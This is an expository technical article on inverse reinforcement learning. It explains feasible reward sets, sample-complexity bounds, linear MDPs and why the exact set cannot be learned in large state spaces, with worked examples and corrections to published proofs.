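# Learning the set of rewards that explain behaviour in large state spaces: inverse reinforcement learning with function approximation

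## Background: many rewards explain the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and an algorithm looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In IRL, the algorithm is instead given behaviour, such as recordings of an experienced driver, and has to find a reward that explains it. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave three algorithms for it.

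Learning a driver's reward, rather than just copying the driver, helps to explain the driver's choices. The reward can also carry over to surroundings where the copied behaviour fails. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, using a three-by-three grid with an obstacle in the middle that bounced the agent back 80% of the time. They then lowered that probability to 50%, 20% and zero. The copied policy did worse the more the new grid differed from the original, while a reward recovered from the original grid still led to an optimal policy in the new ones.

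Many rewards explain the same behaviour, and recording more of it does not show which reward is the true one. Some researchers therefore estimate all the rewards that fit. This works when there are few enough states to list one by one, but it fails in large problems, so researchers have had to look for something weaker to learn.

### Markov decision processes

The theory models the agent's world as a Markov decision process (MDP) with S states, A actions and episodes of H stages, where H is called the horizon. At each stage h, the agent sees the current state s and picks an action a. The next state is s′ with probability p_h(s′ | s, a), which doesn't depend on earlier states or actions. The reward r_h(s, a) is a number between −1 and 1.

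A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state at each stage. Its Q-value, Q_h(s, a), is the total reward the agent can expect after taking action a in state s at stage h and following π from then on. Write V_h(s) for the average of the Q-values over the actions that π itself would take there. The two fit together in a recursion:

Q_h(s, a) = r_h(s, a) + Σ_s′ p_h(s′ | s, a) V_{h+1}(s′), with V_{H+1} = 0.

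The difference Q_h(s, a) − V_h(s) is the advantage of action a. If no action has a positive advantage in any state at any stage, deviating from the policy cannot increase the expected return, so the policy is optimal.

The return J is the expected total reward over a whole episode. There is a second way to compute it, which matters a good deal for IRL. Let d_h(s, a) be the probability that the policy is in state s and takes action a at stage h. These numbers are the policy's occupancy measure, and the return is a weighted sum:

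J(r) = Σ d_h(s, a) r_h(s, a), over all states, actions and stages.

So the occupancy measure is enough to compute a policy's expected return under any reward. J^E(r) denotes the expected return of the expert's policy under reward r, and J*(r) denotes the highest expected return any policy could achieve. Some papers use an infinite horizon and discount later rewards by a factor γ, in which case 1/(1 − γ) roughly corresponds to the horizon H.

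### One choice, infinitely many rewards

The smallest nontrivial case has one state, one stage and two actions. A driver can take the motorway or the back road, and takes the motorway every morning. Let x be the reward for the motorway and y the reward for the back road. The driver earns x, and the best possible return is the larger of x and y, so the driver is optimal exactly when x ≥ y.

We can learn only that inequality from the recordings. If x and y both range from −1 to 1, the candidate rewards form a square, and half of the square satisfies the inequality. The zero reward (0, 0) fits, since every policy is optimal under it. So does any constant reward, such as (0.7, 0.7). If (1, 0) fits, then so does (0.01, 0) or any other positive rescaling. Another thousand mornings of data would not distinguish (1, 0.99), which describes a driver who hardly cares which road they take, from (1, −1),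 which describes one who strongly dislikes the back road.

Ng and Russell called this ambiguity degeneracy and treated it as the key issue from the start. Choi and Kim (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, restate Ng and Russell's theorem as a list of inequalities, one per state and action, and point out that infinitely many rewards satisfy them, always including the zero reward. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, still have to take extra steps to guard against a constant reward, because a solver that only checks the constraints may well return one.

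All these rewards explain why the driver takes the motorway, but they can lead to different choices when the environment changes. Suppose a toll reduces the motorway's reward by 0.5. Under the reward (1, 0.9), the driver should now switch to the back road, which is worth 0.9 against the motorway's 0.5. Under (1, −1), the driver should stay on the motorway. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, make the general point that rewards that fit equally well can induce different optimal policies in a new environment, even when the learner knows the expert's policy exactly. Modelling the expert as noisily rather than perfectly optimal does not make the reward unique. The 2021 transfer guarantees of Metelli and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that every reward that fits the expert in the old environment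 also fits the policy the expert would adopt in the new one.

*How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) describes three responses to this ambiguity. Most algorithms add a rule for choosing one reward, such as picking the one that puts the widest margin between the expert's actions and the alternatives. Others use more information, such as demonstrations from several environments or a person's comparisons between behaviours. The third approach keeps every reward that fits the expert's behaviour.

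Keeping all the rewards that explain the behaviour is mainly useful for analysis. A learner has only estimates of the transitions and the expert's policy, and Metelli and colleagues wanted to know how errors in those estimates affect the reward. If they had fixed a rule for choosing one reward, the answer would have depended on that rule. They therefore studied the whole set and treated each IRL algorithm as a function that picks one member of it afterwards. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) also postpones the choice, which allows it to analyse how much data the problem itself requires.

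Even after estimating the set of rewards, someone still has to choose one from it, and how they choose matters. In the 2021 experiments, on 200 randomly generated MDPs, picking a reward at random from the estimated set gave better policies as data accumulated, but the policies improved more slowly than with any of three standard selection criteria.

### The feasible reward set

The set of fitting rewards has a name, the feasible reward set, and a short definition. For an expert who is exactly optimal it is

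R = { r : J*(r) = J^E(r) }.

Without the restriction to rewards between −1 and 1, the set would be unbounded, because if r explains the behaviour, so does every positive multiple of r.

The definition above, from *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025), compares only returns from the start of an episode, so it does not require the expert to have a policy in states the expert never enters. Metelli and colleagues instead require non-positive advantages in every state at every stage, including states the expert never enters.

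Under the stricter definition one can write down every member of the set explicitly. Metelli and colleagues use this form, which goes back to the 2021 paper:

r_h(s, a) = V_h(s) − Σ_s′ p_h(s′ | s, a) V_{h+1}(s′) − A_h(s, a) · 1[the expert never takes a in s at stage h].

The formula takes any state values V_h(s), with V_{H+1} = 0, and any penalties A_h(s, a) ≥ 0 for the actions the expert avoids. It yields a reward under which the expert is optimal, provided that the reward stays between −1 and 1, and every feasible reward arises this way. In the road example, V is x and the penalty on the back road is x − y, which must be non-negative, so we recover the earlier inequality. The V terms only shift reward between stages without changing which action is best (the literature calls this reward shaping). The penalties measure how much worse the untaken actions are, and we can infer only that they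 are non-negative from the expert's behaviour.

Real demonstrators are seldom exactly optimal. For an expert whose shortfall lies in a known range from L to U, with 0 ≤ L ≤ U, Lazzati and colleagues define

R(L, U) = { r : L ≤ J*(r) − J^E(r) ≤ U }.

Setting L = U = 0 gives the original set. In the road example, the shortfall is y − x when the back road is better and zero otherwise. If L = 0 and U is above zero, the set also includes a strip along the line x = y on the side where the back road is better. If L is above zero, the set contains only a strip on that side. This excludes the zero reward, because every policy has zero shortfall under a constant reward.

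This definition generalises one from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024). In that paper, one expert is optimal and the others are imperfect, each with a known upper bound ξ on how far its value falls below the optimal expert's in any state. Imperfect experts can rule out more rewards, but only if they behave differently from the optimal one. In one example, the optimal expert takes one action and an imperfect expert takes the other, so the reward of the first action must exceed that of the second, but by no more than ξ. With rewards between 0 and 1 and ξ = 0.1, the reward pairs that fit shrink from 50% of the square to 9.5%.

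Kim and colleagues intersect the constraints from several imperfect demonstrators, without requiring an optimal expert. Each demonstrator has a declared bound on how far they fall short of optimal. If a bound is too small, the intersection can exclude the true reward, so the guarantees assume that the bounds are large enough.

### What it means to learn a set

A learner that works from samples produces an estimated set R̂, and the theory mostly uses the Hausdorff distance to measure how far R̂ is from the true set R. This requires a distance between two single rewards, for which Metelli and colleagues use the largest gap |r_h(s, a) − r̂_h(s, a)| over all states, actions and stages. Each reward in R has a distance to the nearest reward in R̂, and each reward in R̂ has a distance to the nearest reward in R. The Hausdorff distance is the largest of all these distances.

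Both directions are necessary. Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the two halves of a closely related criterion to recall and precision. Suppose a learner in the road example returns the entire square. Its recall is perfect because the square contains every true reward, but the square also contains (−1, 1), which is at distance 1 from the nearest reward that fits the behaviour. A learner that returns only the zero reward has perfect precision but misses (1, −1), also by a distance of 1. The Hausdorff distance is therefore 1 in both cases.

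Under a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee, the Hausdorff distance between R and R̂ is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. An algorithm's sample complexity is the number of samples it needs to meet this guarantee.

How the learner may collect samples also matters. With a generative model, it can choose any state, action and stage and receive a random next state, and it can ask what the expert would do in any state. A simulator that can be reset at will comes close to this. With a forward model, the learner has to start each episode at the beginning and act its way forward, like a robot in a building. Lindner and colleagues gave the first sample guarantees for IRL without a generative model, of order H⁵SA/ε² up to logarithms. They measured error by the value at stake from the starting state. Some such change in the error measure is unavoidable, because a learner that can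 hardly ever reach a state cannot be expected to learn the rewards there accurately. The distance between rewards therefore has to weight each state by how often some policy could visit it.

### The tabular method and its price

When the states fit in a table, estimating the feasible set is straightforward. The learner queries every combination of state, action and stage repeatedly and estimates each transition probability as the fraction of times that next state came up. It also records which action the expert takes in every state; for a deterministic expert, one query per state and stage is enough. For each state, action and stage, it then requires that the action's advantage over the expert's policy, computed with the estimated transitions, be at most zero. The rewards that satisfy all these inequalities form the estimated feasible set. Metelli and colleagues analyse US-IRL (for uniform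 sampling), a version that samples every entry of the table once per round and stops when the error bounds for all entries are at most ε.

They show that US-IRL needs on the order of

(H³SA/ε²) · (log(1/δ) + S)

samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a fixed δ and many states the last S dominates, and the cost grows with S². The square has a simple source. There are SA distributions to estimate at each stage, and each of them spreads over up to S next states. The 2021 analysis had a bound that was only linear in S, but under a more forgiving criterion, which fixes one reward in each set in advance and checks only those. The Hausdorff distance covers the worst reward in the set, and for some reward or other an error anywhere in the transition table will matter.

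A cleverer algorithm would not do better. In the same 2023 paper the authors prove that for any PAC algorithm there is a problem on which the expected number of samples is at least

(1/1024) · (H³SA/ε²) · (½ log(1/δ) + S/5),

given at least 9 states, 2 actions and 12 stages, and δ no larger than 1/32. This matches the upper bound up to constants and logarithms, and it holds even if the learner gets the expert's policy for free. Poiani and colleagues prove a lower bound with the same dependence on S and A for their setting, in the discounted case. They also find an extra term that grows as the imperfect experts' actions become rarer, so the smaller feasible set comes at a price in data.

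Thirty yes-or-no variables, such as 30 facts about a patient, are a modest description of a real system, but they produce 2³⁰ states, about 1.07 billion. With 2 actions and 12 stages, the tabular method must impose about 26 billion inequalities. For the same problem, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 1/32, the lower bound is roughly 8 × 10¹⁹ samples. A simulator producing a billion samples a second would need about 2,500 years to generate them, and adding one more variable would quadruple that time.

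This is a worst case, and it comes from unusual problems in which each action slightly changes the probability of moving to a large share of all the states. A panel on which each action flips one switch would be far easier to learn for an algorithm that used this structure. But the tabular method also needs the expert's action in every state, and at one state per second, a single pass through 2³⁰ states takes 34 years. Reinforcement learning usually handles large state spaces by describing states and actions with a short list of features, as in linear MDPs, and Lazzati and colleagues prove that even this does not make the exact feasible set practical to learn.

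## Linear features and the rewards they allow

A learner can replace a huge table of states with a short list of features only if the rewards and the transitions both depend on those features in some simple way. In a linear MDP the dependence is linear. Each state-action pair has a vector φ(s, a) of d numbers, which the learner knows. At each stage h there are also weights θ_h and μ_h, which the learner does not know, such that

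r_h(s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), θ_h⟩ and p_h(s′ | s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), μ_h(s′)⟩.

Here ⟨x, y⟩ is the inner product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. The reward weights θ_h are a single list of d numbers, while the transition weights μ_h(s′) are a different list of d numbers for each next state s′. Some of the transition weights may be negative, as long as the inner products are still probabilities.

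Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019) use this definition in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*. They also limit the length of each feature vector to at most 1, and the lengths of θ_h and of the sum of μ_h(s′) over all next states to at most √d. (Lazzati and colleagues sum absolute values instead, which is slightly stricter.) Without a limit on the features, a limit on the weights would not restrict the problem, since doubling every feature and halving every weight leaves it unchanged.

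The definition is easiest to picture when the features of each state-action pair are non-negative and add up to 1. Each pair is then a blend of d prototypes, each with its own reward and its own distribution over next states. For example, a pair with features (0.7, 0.3) has a reward equal to 70% of the first prototype's reward plus 30% of the second's, and its next state is drawn from the first prototype's distribution 70% of the time and from the second's otherwise. Any tabular MDP also fits the definition, with one feature for each state-action pair, but then d = SA and the features don't make the problem any smaller.

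In *Sample-Optimal Parametric Q-Learning Using Linearly Additive Features*, Yang and Wang (2019) assume linear transitions but allow any reward function. This assumption is enough when the learner observes the reward. In IRL the reward is unknown, so the family of candidate rewards must also have structure.

### Why every Q-function is linear

Take any policy and substitute the two formulas into the recursion for its Q-value:

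Q_h(s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), θ_h⟩ + Σ_s′ ⟨φ(s, a), μ_h(s′)⟩ V_{h+1}(s′).

The vector φ(s, a) does not depend on s′, so we can take it outside the sum:

Q_h(s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), w_h⟩, where w_h = θ_h + Σ_s′ V_{h+1}(s′) μ_h(s′).

This argument holds whatever the shape of V_{h+1}, so d numbers, the entries of w_h, determine any policy's Q-function at each stage. The norm bounds also limit the size of w_h. Since θ_h has length at most √d and the values are at most H, w_h has length at most 2H√d.

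In ordinary reinforcement learning this removes the need to visit every state, because an observation in one state helps to estimate w_h, which gives the Q-values in all the others. Jin and colleagues' algorithm works backwards from the last stage. It uses least squares to fit w_h to the observed rewards plus the estimated value of the next state, and it adds a bonus for actions whose features point in directions with little data, so that the learner explores them. Over T steps, its total shortfall against the optimal policy is of order √(d³H³T) up to logarithms, with no dependence on S or A.

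The learner does this without knowing the transitions. Each state has d unknown numbers in μ_h, so with infinitely many states no finite sample could determine them all. But the algorithm needs only sums of μ_h weighted by the value functions it computes, and each sum is a list of d numbers.

### How much the assumption rules out

The transitions at one stage can be written as a table, with a row for each state-action pair and a column for each next state. In a linear MDP every row is a combination of the same d rows, so the table has rank at most d. This is a severe restriction, even for environments that can be described in one sentence. Suppose the panel on which each action flips one switch now has 30 switches. Each of the 2³⁰ states is the certain result of some action, so the table contains 2³⁰ rows with a single 1, each in a different column. Reproducing these rows takes at least 2³⁰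 features, which is too many for the linear MDP to be useful.

Jin and colleagues concede that the requirement "could be strong in practice", and Lazzati and colleagues think it is too strong to apply consistently to real problems. But it is hard to weaken, because many algorithms repeatedly update a linear Q-function by one step of the recursion and go wrong if the result is no longer linear. Yang and Wang prove that, for a linear reward, the updates stay linear if and only if the transitions are linear too.

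Researchers have also studied two wider classes of problem, both of which contain the linear MDPs, as Lazzati and colleagues note in their 2025 paper. An impossibility result for linear MDPs therefore applies to both classes. The first is problems with low Bellman rank, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which candidate value functions can be wrong across different policies. In a linear MDP it is at most d. The second is problems with low eluder dimension, which is roughly the number of observations that can be surprising before the candidates' values everywhere else are settled. Linear mixture MDPs are a separate setting, in which the transitions are an unknown blend of d known transition models and the rewards are unrestricted.

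### The feasible set with linear rewards

When the rewards are linear, a candidate reward consists of H weight vectors, dH numbers in all. A policy's return is then linear in the weights, so requiring that a policy do no better than the expert gives one linear inequality per policy, which the zero reward always satisfies. The feasible set is therefore a convex cone truncated by the bounds on the rewards and weights. It contains zero, every scaled-down copy of a member and every average of two members.

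There are far too many policies to check one at a time, so Lazzati and colleagues describe the set through Q-values instead. The expert is optimal if, in the states it visits, the actions it takes have the highest Q-value under the optimal policy. (States that it meets with probability zero can break the rule without affecting the return.) The optimal Q-function is the Q-function of some policy, so it is linear as well. At every stage there must therefore be a weight vector w_h such that

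⟨φ(s, a^E), w_h⟩ ≥ ⟨φ(s, a), w_h⟩

for each visited state s, each action a^E that the expert takes there and each action a that it could have taken. Rearranging the recursion then gives the reward weights:

θ_h = w_h − Σ_s′ max_a′ ⟨φ(s′, a′), w_{h+1}⟩ μ_h(s′), with w_{H+1} = 0.

Any w_1, …, w_H that satisfy the inequalities yield a feasible reward, provided the reward and its weights stay within their bounds, and every feasible linear reward arises this way.

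The subtraction matters because w_h scores an action by its immediate reward and everything that follows, while θ_h covers only the immediate reward. Suppose a commuter can leave home by the motorway, with features (1, 0), which leads to the ring road, or by the back road, with features (0, 1), which leads to the town centre. The second stage offers no choice, and its features are (1, 0) on the ring road and (0, 1) in the centre. The commuter takes the motorway, so the first entry of w_1 must be at least as large as the second, while w_2 can be anything. Take w_1 = (1, 0.8) and w_2 = (0.9, 0.1). The ring road is then worth 0.9 and the centre 0.1, so the first-stage reward weights are θ_1 = (1 − 0.9, 0.8 − 0.1) = (0.1, 0.7). This reward explains the commuter's choice even though the back road has the higher immediate reward, because the motorway's total is 0.1 + 0.9 = 1 and the back road's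 is 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8.

### One expert, two feature maps

How many rewards explain the expert's behaviour depends heavily on the features. Lazzati and colleagues give two examples, each with a single stage, two equally likely states, s₁ and s₂, and two actions, a₁ and a₂. The expert takes a₁ in both states. Each example has one feature, so a single weight θ between −1 and 1 determines the reward.

In the first example, the feature is 1 for a₁ and 0 for a₂ in both states. The reward is then θ for a₁ and 0 for a₂, so the expert is optimal for the half of the family with θ ≥ 0. The 2024 paper gives the range as 0 < θ ≤ 1, but the zero reward, θ = 0, belongs to it too. The 2025 paper uses the same feature in a proof and includes θ = 0.

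In the second example, the expert behaves exactly as before and the feature is still 1 for a₁ and 0 for a₂ in s₁, but in s₂ these values are swapped. The expert now chooses the action with the higher feature value in s₁, which requires θ ≥ 0, and the action with the lower value in s₂, which requires θ ≤ 0. Only the zero reward explains both choices. If each state and action could have its own reward, many other rewards would explain the same behaviour.

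A feasible set that contains only the zero reward occurs only in problems like these, where the transitions play no part. When there are at least two stages, the next-state probabilities must sum to 1, so ⟨φ(s, a), Σ_s′ μ_1(s′)⟩ = 1 for every state and action. The vector Σ_s′ μ_1(s′) therefore gives a reward of 1 everywhere, and its multiples give every other constant. A constant reward fits any expert, so the feasible set of a linear MDP with two or more stages always contains the constant rewards, which are no more informative than zero.

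### Comparing actions within each state

Lazzati and colleagues (2024) give a test for whether a feature map leaves only uninformative rewards. At each stage, one set contains the features of all the actions that the expert takes in visited states, and another contains the features of all the actions it passes up. They state in a proposition that if no hyperplane separates the two sets at any stage, only the zero reward is feasible.

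The proposition is wrong. A counterexample needs only one feature, one stage and two states. In the first state, the expert's action has feature value 1/3 and the alternative has 0. In the second, the expert's action has 1 and the alternative has 2/3. With a single feature, a hyperplane is a cut-off value, and no cut-off has 1/3 and 1 on one side and 0 and 2/3 on the other. Yet with weight 1, each action's reward equals its feature value, so the expert's action earns more than the alternative in both states. The expert is therefore optimal under this weight, and also under every other weight from 0 to 1.

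The error is in the proof step that replaces a comparison within each state with a single hyperplane for all states. Separation is sufficient but not necessary for a non-zero weight vector to fit. The alternative in the second state scores higher than the expert's action in the first, but this doesn't matter because the expert never has to choose between them.

The right objects to look at are the differences

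δ(s, a) = φ(s, a^E) − φ(s, a),

one for each visited state and each alternative action. A vector w_h fits if its inner product with every difference is at least zero. The demonstrations reveal a preference at that stage if some w_h also makes at least one of these products positive. For an expert who takes one action per state, and finitely many differences, a standard result on linear inequalities (Stiemke's lemma) gives the exact condition for failure: no such w_h exists precisely when we can multiply the differences by positive numbers so that they add up to zero. In the second of the two examples above, the differences are 1 and −1, and they cancel. In the counterexample they are 1/3 and 1/3, which cannot cancel.

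Each newly visited state adds differences, which can only shrink the cone. But if the expert is optimal for a reward that is linear in the features, that reward satisfies every inequality and so stays in the cone.

### When the feature map is wrong

That protection disappears if the true reward is not linear in the features. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests thinking of the features as hand-designed reward terms or as pretrained representations, and either may leave out something the expert cares about. If so, the true reward lies outside the family, and no amount of data will correct the omission.

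Sometimes a missing feature is obvious because the inequalities conflict and only uninformative rewards are left. The omission is more worrying when there is no such sign. Suppose a driver takes the coast road for the view, and the coast road is also faster. If speed is the only feature, every non-negative weight on speed fits, as in the first example, but none of these rewards depends on the view. In a town where the scenic road is slow, every positive weight on speed wrongly favours the faster road.

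Adding features makes the family more likely to contain the true reward, but it also lets in more rewards that fit the behaviour, which restricting the family is meant to limit. *Learning true objectives* (Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues, 2024) treats features as prior knowledge that helps identify the reward when experts choose with some randomness.

Recent work on robots addresses a related problem, where the right features are available but the demonstrations give too little information about some of them. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) points out that demonstrations alone cannot show whether a person gives a feature no weight or wasn't attending to it. Its method shows people explanations that prompt them to give corrective demonstrations. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses targeted questions about preferences instead. Both methods start from a list of candidate features, so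 neither helps when the feature that matters is missing from it.

*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to that case. It considers an expert, such as a doctor, who may have seen information that the dataset lacks. The method adds a hidden quantity to the reward and uses its size to estimate how much information may be missing, without trying to reconstruct that information. Other work on misspecification does not relax the assumption about the reward class. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025), for instance, allows the expert's policy to lie outside the learner's policy class but still assumes that the true reward is in the reward class.

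*Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct experiments. In a simulated eight-zone building, one agent sets the insulation and airflow while a second runs the heating and cooling, and the first has to infer the second's reward from its behaviour. When the true reward contained products of temperatures in different zones but the features allowed only squares, the first agent's return stayed between −128.4 and −129.5, against −129.6 with the right features. Fixing three weights at 1 when their true values were 8, 3 and 8 lowered the return only slightly, to −129.9. An agent that ignored its influence on the second scored −153.2.

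These results are encouraging for control but much less so for learning rewards. The three fixed weights were badly wrong, but the return hardly changed because the observed behaviour barely depended on them. A good return is therefore poor evidence that the reward is right. Kusaka and colleagues acknowledge that in continuous problems the recovered reward is "only as good as the chosen basis".

Ordinary reinforcement learning at least degrades gradually as the rewards and transitions depart from linearity. If they are within ζ of linear, Jin and colleagues can still guarantee a policy whose extra loss is of order ζdH², up to logarithmic factors. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) notes that some loss of this kind is unavoidable in general, and *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves a similar limit for learning rewards.

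The exact feasible set has no such tolerance. Suppose there are two equally likely states and one feature, and that under weight 1 the expert's action beats the alternative by 1 in the first state and by 0.01 in the second. If a small error in the feature changes the 0.01 to −0.01, the expert's action is optimal in the first state only if the weight is nonnegative, and in the second only if it is nonpositive, so zero is the only feasible weight. Yet under weight 1 the expert would lose only 0.01 in the second state, an average of 0.005 across the two states.

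## Why the exact set cannot be learned when there are many states

A single action by the expert can change the feasible set as drastically as a small error in a feature can. A learner who wants the exact set therefore has to check almost every state. Lazzati and colleagues use this to prove that the number of expert samples must grow in proportion to the number of states S, even in a very easy setting: a linear MDP where the learner can ask what the expert would do in any state and the expert never randomises.

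### One deviation among S states

The proof uses single-stage episodes, so transitions don't matter. There are S equally likely states and two actions, a₁ and a₂. As in the earlier two-state example, the only feature indicates whether the action is a₁, so the reward for a₁ is the feature's weight θ, which lies between −1 and 1, and the reward for a₂ is 0.

We now compare S + 1 experts. One always takes a₁. Each of the others takes a₂ in one state, different for each expert, and a₁ everywhere else. The first expert's feasible set is again the whole interval from 0 to 1. For each of the others, taking a₁ requires θ ≥ 0 and taking a₂ requires θ ≤ 0, so only θ = 0 is feasible.

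The Hausdorff distance between these two sets is 1 for any number of states, because θ = 1 is in the first set and the nearest member of the second is θ = 0. If the required accuracy ε is below 1/2, no estimate can be within ε of both sets, so the learner has to find out whether the expert deviates anywhere.

### Counting the queries

Suppose the learner makes at most n queries and faces the constant expert, so every answer is a₁. If it picks states by a fixed rule and n is less than S, it never checks some state. The expert who deviates there would give the same answers, so the learner would return the same estimate for both experts and be wrong about one of them. With a fixed rule, the learner therefore needs S queries.

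Lazzati and colleagues state the same figure, at least S, for learners that choose their queries at random. This is slightly too strong, because a randomised learner misses different states on different runs. We can repair the count by averaging. The n queries cover at most a fraction n/S of the states, so there must be some state j that the learner misses with probability at least 1 − n/S. Whenever it misses j, it returns the same estimate for the constant expert and for the expert who deviates in j, and at least one of those estimates is wrong. The two error probabilities therefore add up to at least 1 − n/S. A PAC guarantee allows each of them to be at most δ, which gives

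2δ ≥ 1 − n/S, or n ≥ (1 − 2δ)S.

With δ = 0.05, the learner has to query 90% of the states. For the system with 30 yes-or-no variables, that is about 970 million queries.

A learner that can only watch the expert does worse, since it can't choose which states it sees. After n demonstrations from random starting states, it has missed a given state with probability (1 − 1/S)^n. Reducing this probability to 2δ takes about S · ln(1/(2δ)) demonstrations, or 2.3 million for a million states and δ = 0.05. If the exceptional state is rarer than the others, the number of demonstrations needed can be arbitrarily large.

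The construction uses an action whose features are all zero. With two or more stages, the definition that Jin and colleagues use does not allow such an action, because its next-state probabilities must add up to 1. This rule does not apply to the single-stage proof, but the construction can easily be changed to satisfy it. Let a₁ have features (1, 0) and a₂ have features (0, 1) in every state. The two weights are then the rewards x and y of the two actions, as in the road example. The constant expert requires x ≥ y, while a deviating expert requires x = y and so leaves only the constant rewards. The reward (1, −1) fits the constant expert and is at distance 1 from the nearest constant reward, so the same count applies.

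This version also works with any number of stages. If the next state is uniformly random regardless of the expert's action, the expert might deviate in any state at any stage, and the learner needs at least (1 − 2δ)SH queries.

### A tiny change in behaviour

With a million states and θ = 1, the constant expert earns 1 per episode on average and a deviating expert earns 0.999999. Every weight from 0 to 1 therefore explains the deviating expert almost perfectly, but of these only zero meets the definition. The feasible set is a discontinuous function of behaviour, because as S grows, the difference between the two experts' occupancy measures shrinks towards zero while the distance between their feasible sets stays at 1. Lazzati and colleagues (2024) call the feasible set "unstable" for this reason.

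Ordinary reinforcement learning does not have this problem. A learner that chooses the wrong action in one state out of a million loses about a millionth of the return, so it can do well without ever visiting that state.

Only the zero reward explains the deviating experts, so they must be indifferent between the two actions everywhere. Real experts usually have preferences, which we can model by assuming that the expert's action is strictly the best one in every state under the true reward. This assumption solves the problem in the one-feature example, since one query then reveals the sign of θ. But the difficulty returns with as few as three features.

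Suppose each state has a point x on a circle of radius 1, with the points evenly spaced. Let a₂ have reward 0 and a₁ have reward b − ⟨u, x⟩, where b is a number and u is a vector with two entries. If b = 1 and u = 0, then a₁ has reward 1 in every state, and the constant expert is strictly optimal. A straight line can also separate any one point on the circle from the rest. If u points towards that point and b is slightly less than the length of u, then a₁ has a negative reward in that state and a positive reward in all the others, so the expert that takes a₂ only in that state is strictly optimal. Each of the S + 1 experts is therefore strictly optimal for some reward.

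Their feasible sets are still at least 1 apart. The reward of 1 for a₁ everywhere fits the constant expert, but any reward that fits the expert who deviates in state j must give a₁ zero or less in j. The learner therefore again needs (1 − 2δ)S queries. Averaging the gaps between rewards over all the states, instead of taking the largest gap, does not help much, because the distance is still about 1/2 for large S.

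Related results cover learners whose model of the expert is slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, characterise how far behaviour can depart from the assumed model before the error in the reward exceeds a given threshold, and find that very mild departures can cause very large errors. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves, for continuous actions, that a slight change to the assumed model can produce a large error in the reward, even if the model changes only at the observed states and actions. In the proof, the observed actions are the ones the person was most likely to take. The lower bound for the feasible set is in one respect more discouraging, because there the learner has exactly the right model of the expert and is missing only one action.

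### Experts who may be imperfect

Lazzati and colleagues extend the lower bound to experts who need not be optimal, but whose shortfall, J*(r) − J^E(r), lies in a known range from L to U, with U below 1. They use the same S + 1 experts as before. The extension is much weaker than it looks, at least when L is zero.

Take L = 0. A positive weight θ costs the constant expert nothing, while a negative weight −t costs it t, so its feasible set runs from −U to 1. An expert who deviates in one state loses θ/S under a positive weight and t(S − 1)/S under a negative one. Its set therefore runs from −US/(S − 1) up to either SU or 1, whichever is smaller. Once U is at least 1/S, both sets reach all the way to 1 and they differ only at the lower end, by

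US/(S − 1) − U = U/(S − 1).

With a million states and U = 0.1, U/(S − 1) is about one ten-millionth. The theorem is still correct, because a PAC algorithm must by definition work for every ε, however small. But the argument only applies when ε is less than half of U/(S − 1), and nobody with a million states is likely to need a reward that accurate.

A positive tolerance U makes the set stable in general, because multiplying a reward by a positive constant multiplies the expert's shortfall by the same constant. Suppose the learner can estimate the shortfall under every candidate reward to within η. A wrongly accepted reward has a true shortfall of at most U + η, so multiplying it by U/(U + η) brings it into the true set. This changes no entry of the reward by more than η/U. The same argument works for wrongly rejected rewards, so the Hausdorff distance between the learned and true sets is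 at most η/U.

In the one-feature example, the shortfall depends only on the share of states in which the expert takes a₂, which a learner can estimate by random sampling. For U = 0.1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the estimate must be within 0.01 of the true share. By Hoeffding's inequality, this takes about 18,500 demonstrations, whether there are a million states or a trillion. The number grows as 1/U², so it increases without limit as the tolerance approaches zero, and the guarantee is lost.

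In the case L > 0, where the expert is known to be imperfect, the published sets contain an error. When L is above 1/S, the formula keeps θ = 1 for the deviating expert, although the expert loses only 1/S under that weight, which is less than L. Without θ = 1, the sets again differ by only U/(S − 1), so the published argument does not work at a fixed accuracy.

The bound does hold for other experts, however. Suppose there are a million states, L = 0.1 and U = 0.2, and the expert takes a₂ in exactly 100,000 of them. Under θ = 1 it loses exactly 0.1, so θ = 1 is feasible. If it takes a₂ in only 99,999 states, it loses slightly less than 0.1 under θ = 1 and even less under smaller positive weights, so no positive weight is feasible. In both cases the negative weights from about −0.22 to −0.11 are feasible. Changing the expert's action in a single state therefore adds or removes a reward that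 is more than 1 away from all the others.

Even a learner that knew the first 99,999 deviations would have to search the remaining 900,001 states for one more, which by the earlier count takes about 810,000 queries when δ = 0.05. So although an upper limit on the expert's shortfall makes the feasible set easier to learn, a positive lower limit creates a new sharp boundary.

### Other kinds of structure

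The bound also applies to linear mixture MDPs, whose rewards are unrestricted. Lazzati and colleagues sketch a proof that learning the feasible set in these MDPs takes S queries. Until the learner has seen what the expert does in a state, it doesn't know which action should have the higher reward there. If the distance between two rewards is the largest gap between them, a single unseen state can cause an error of 1.

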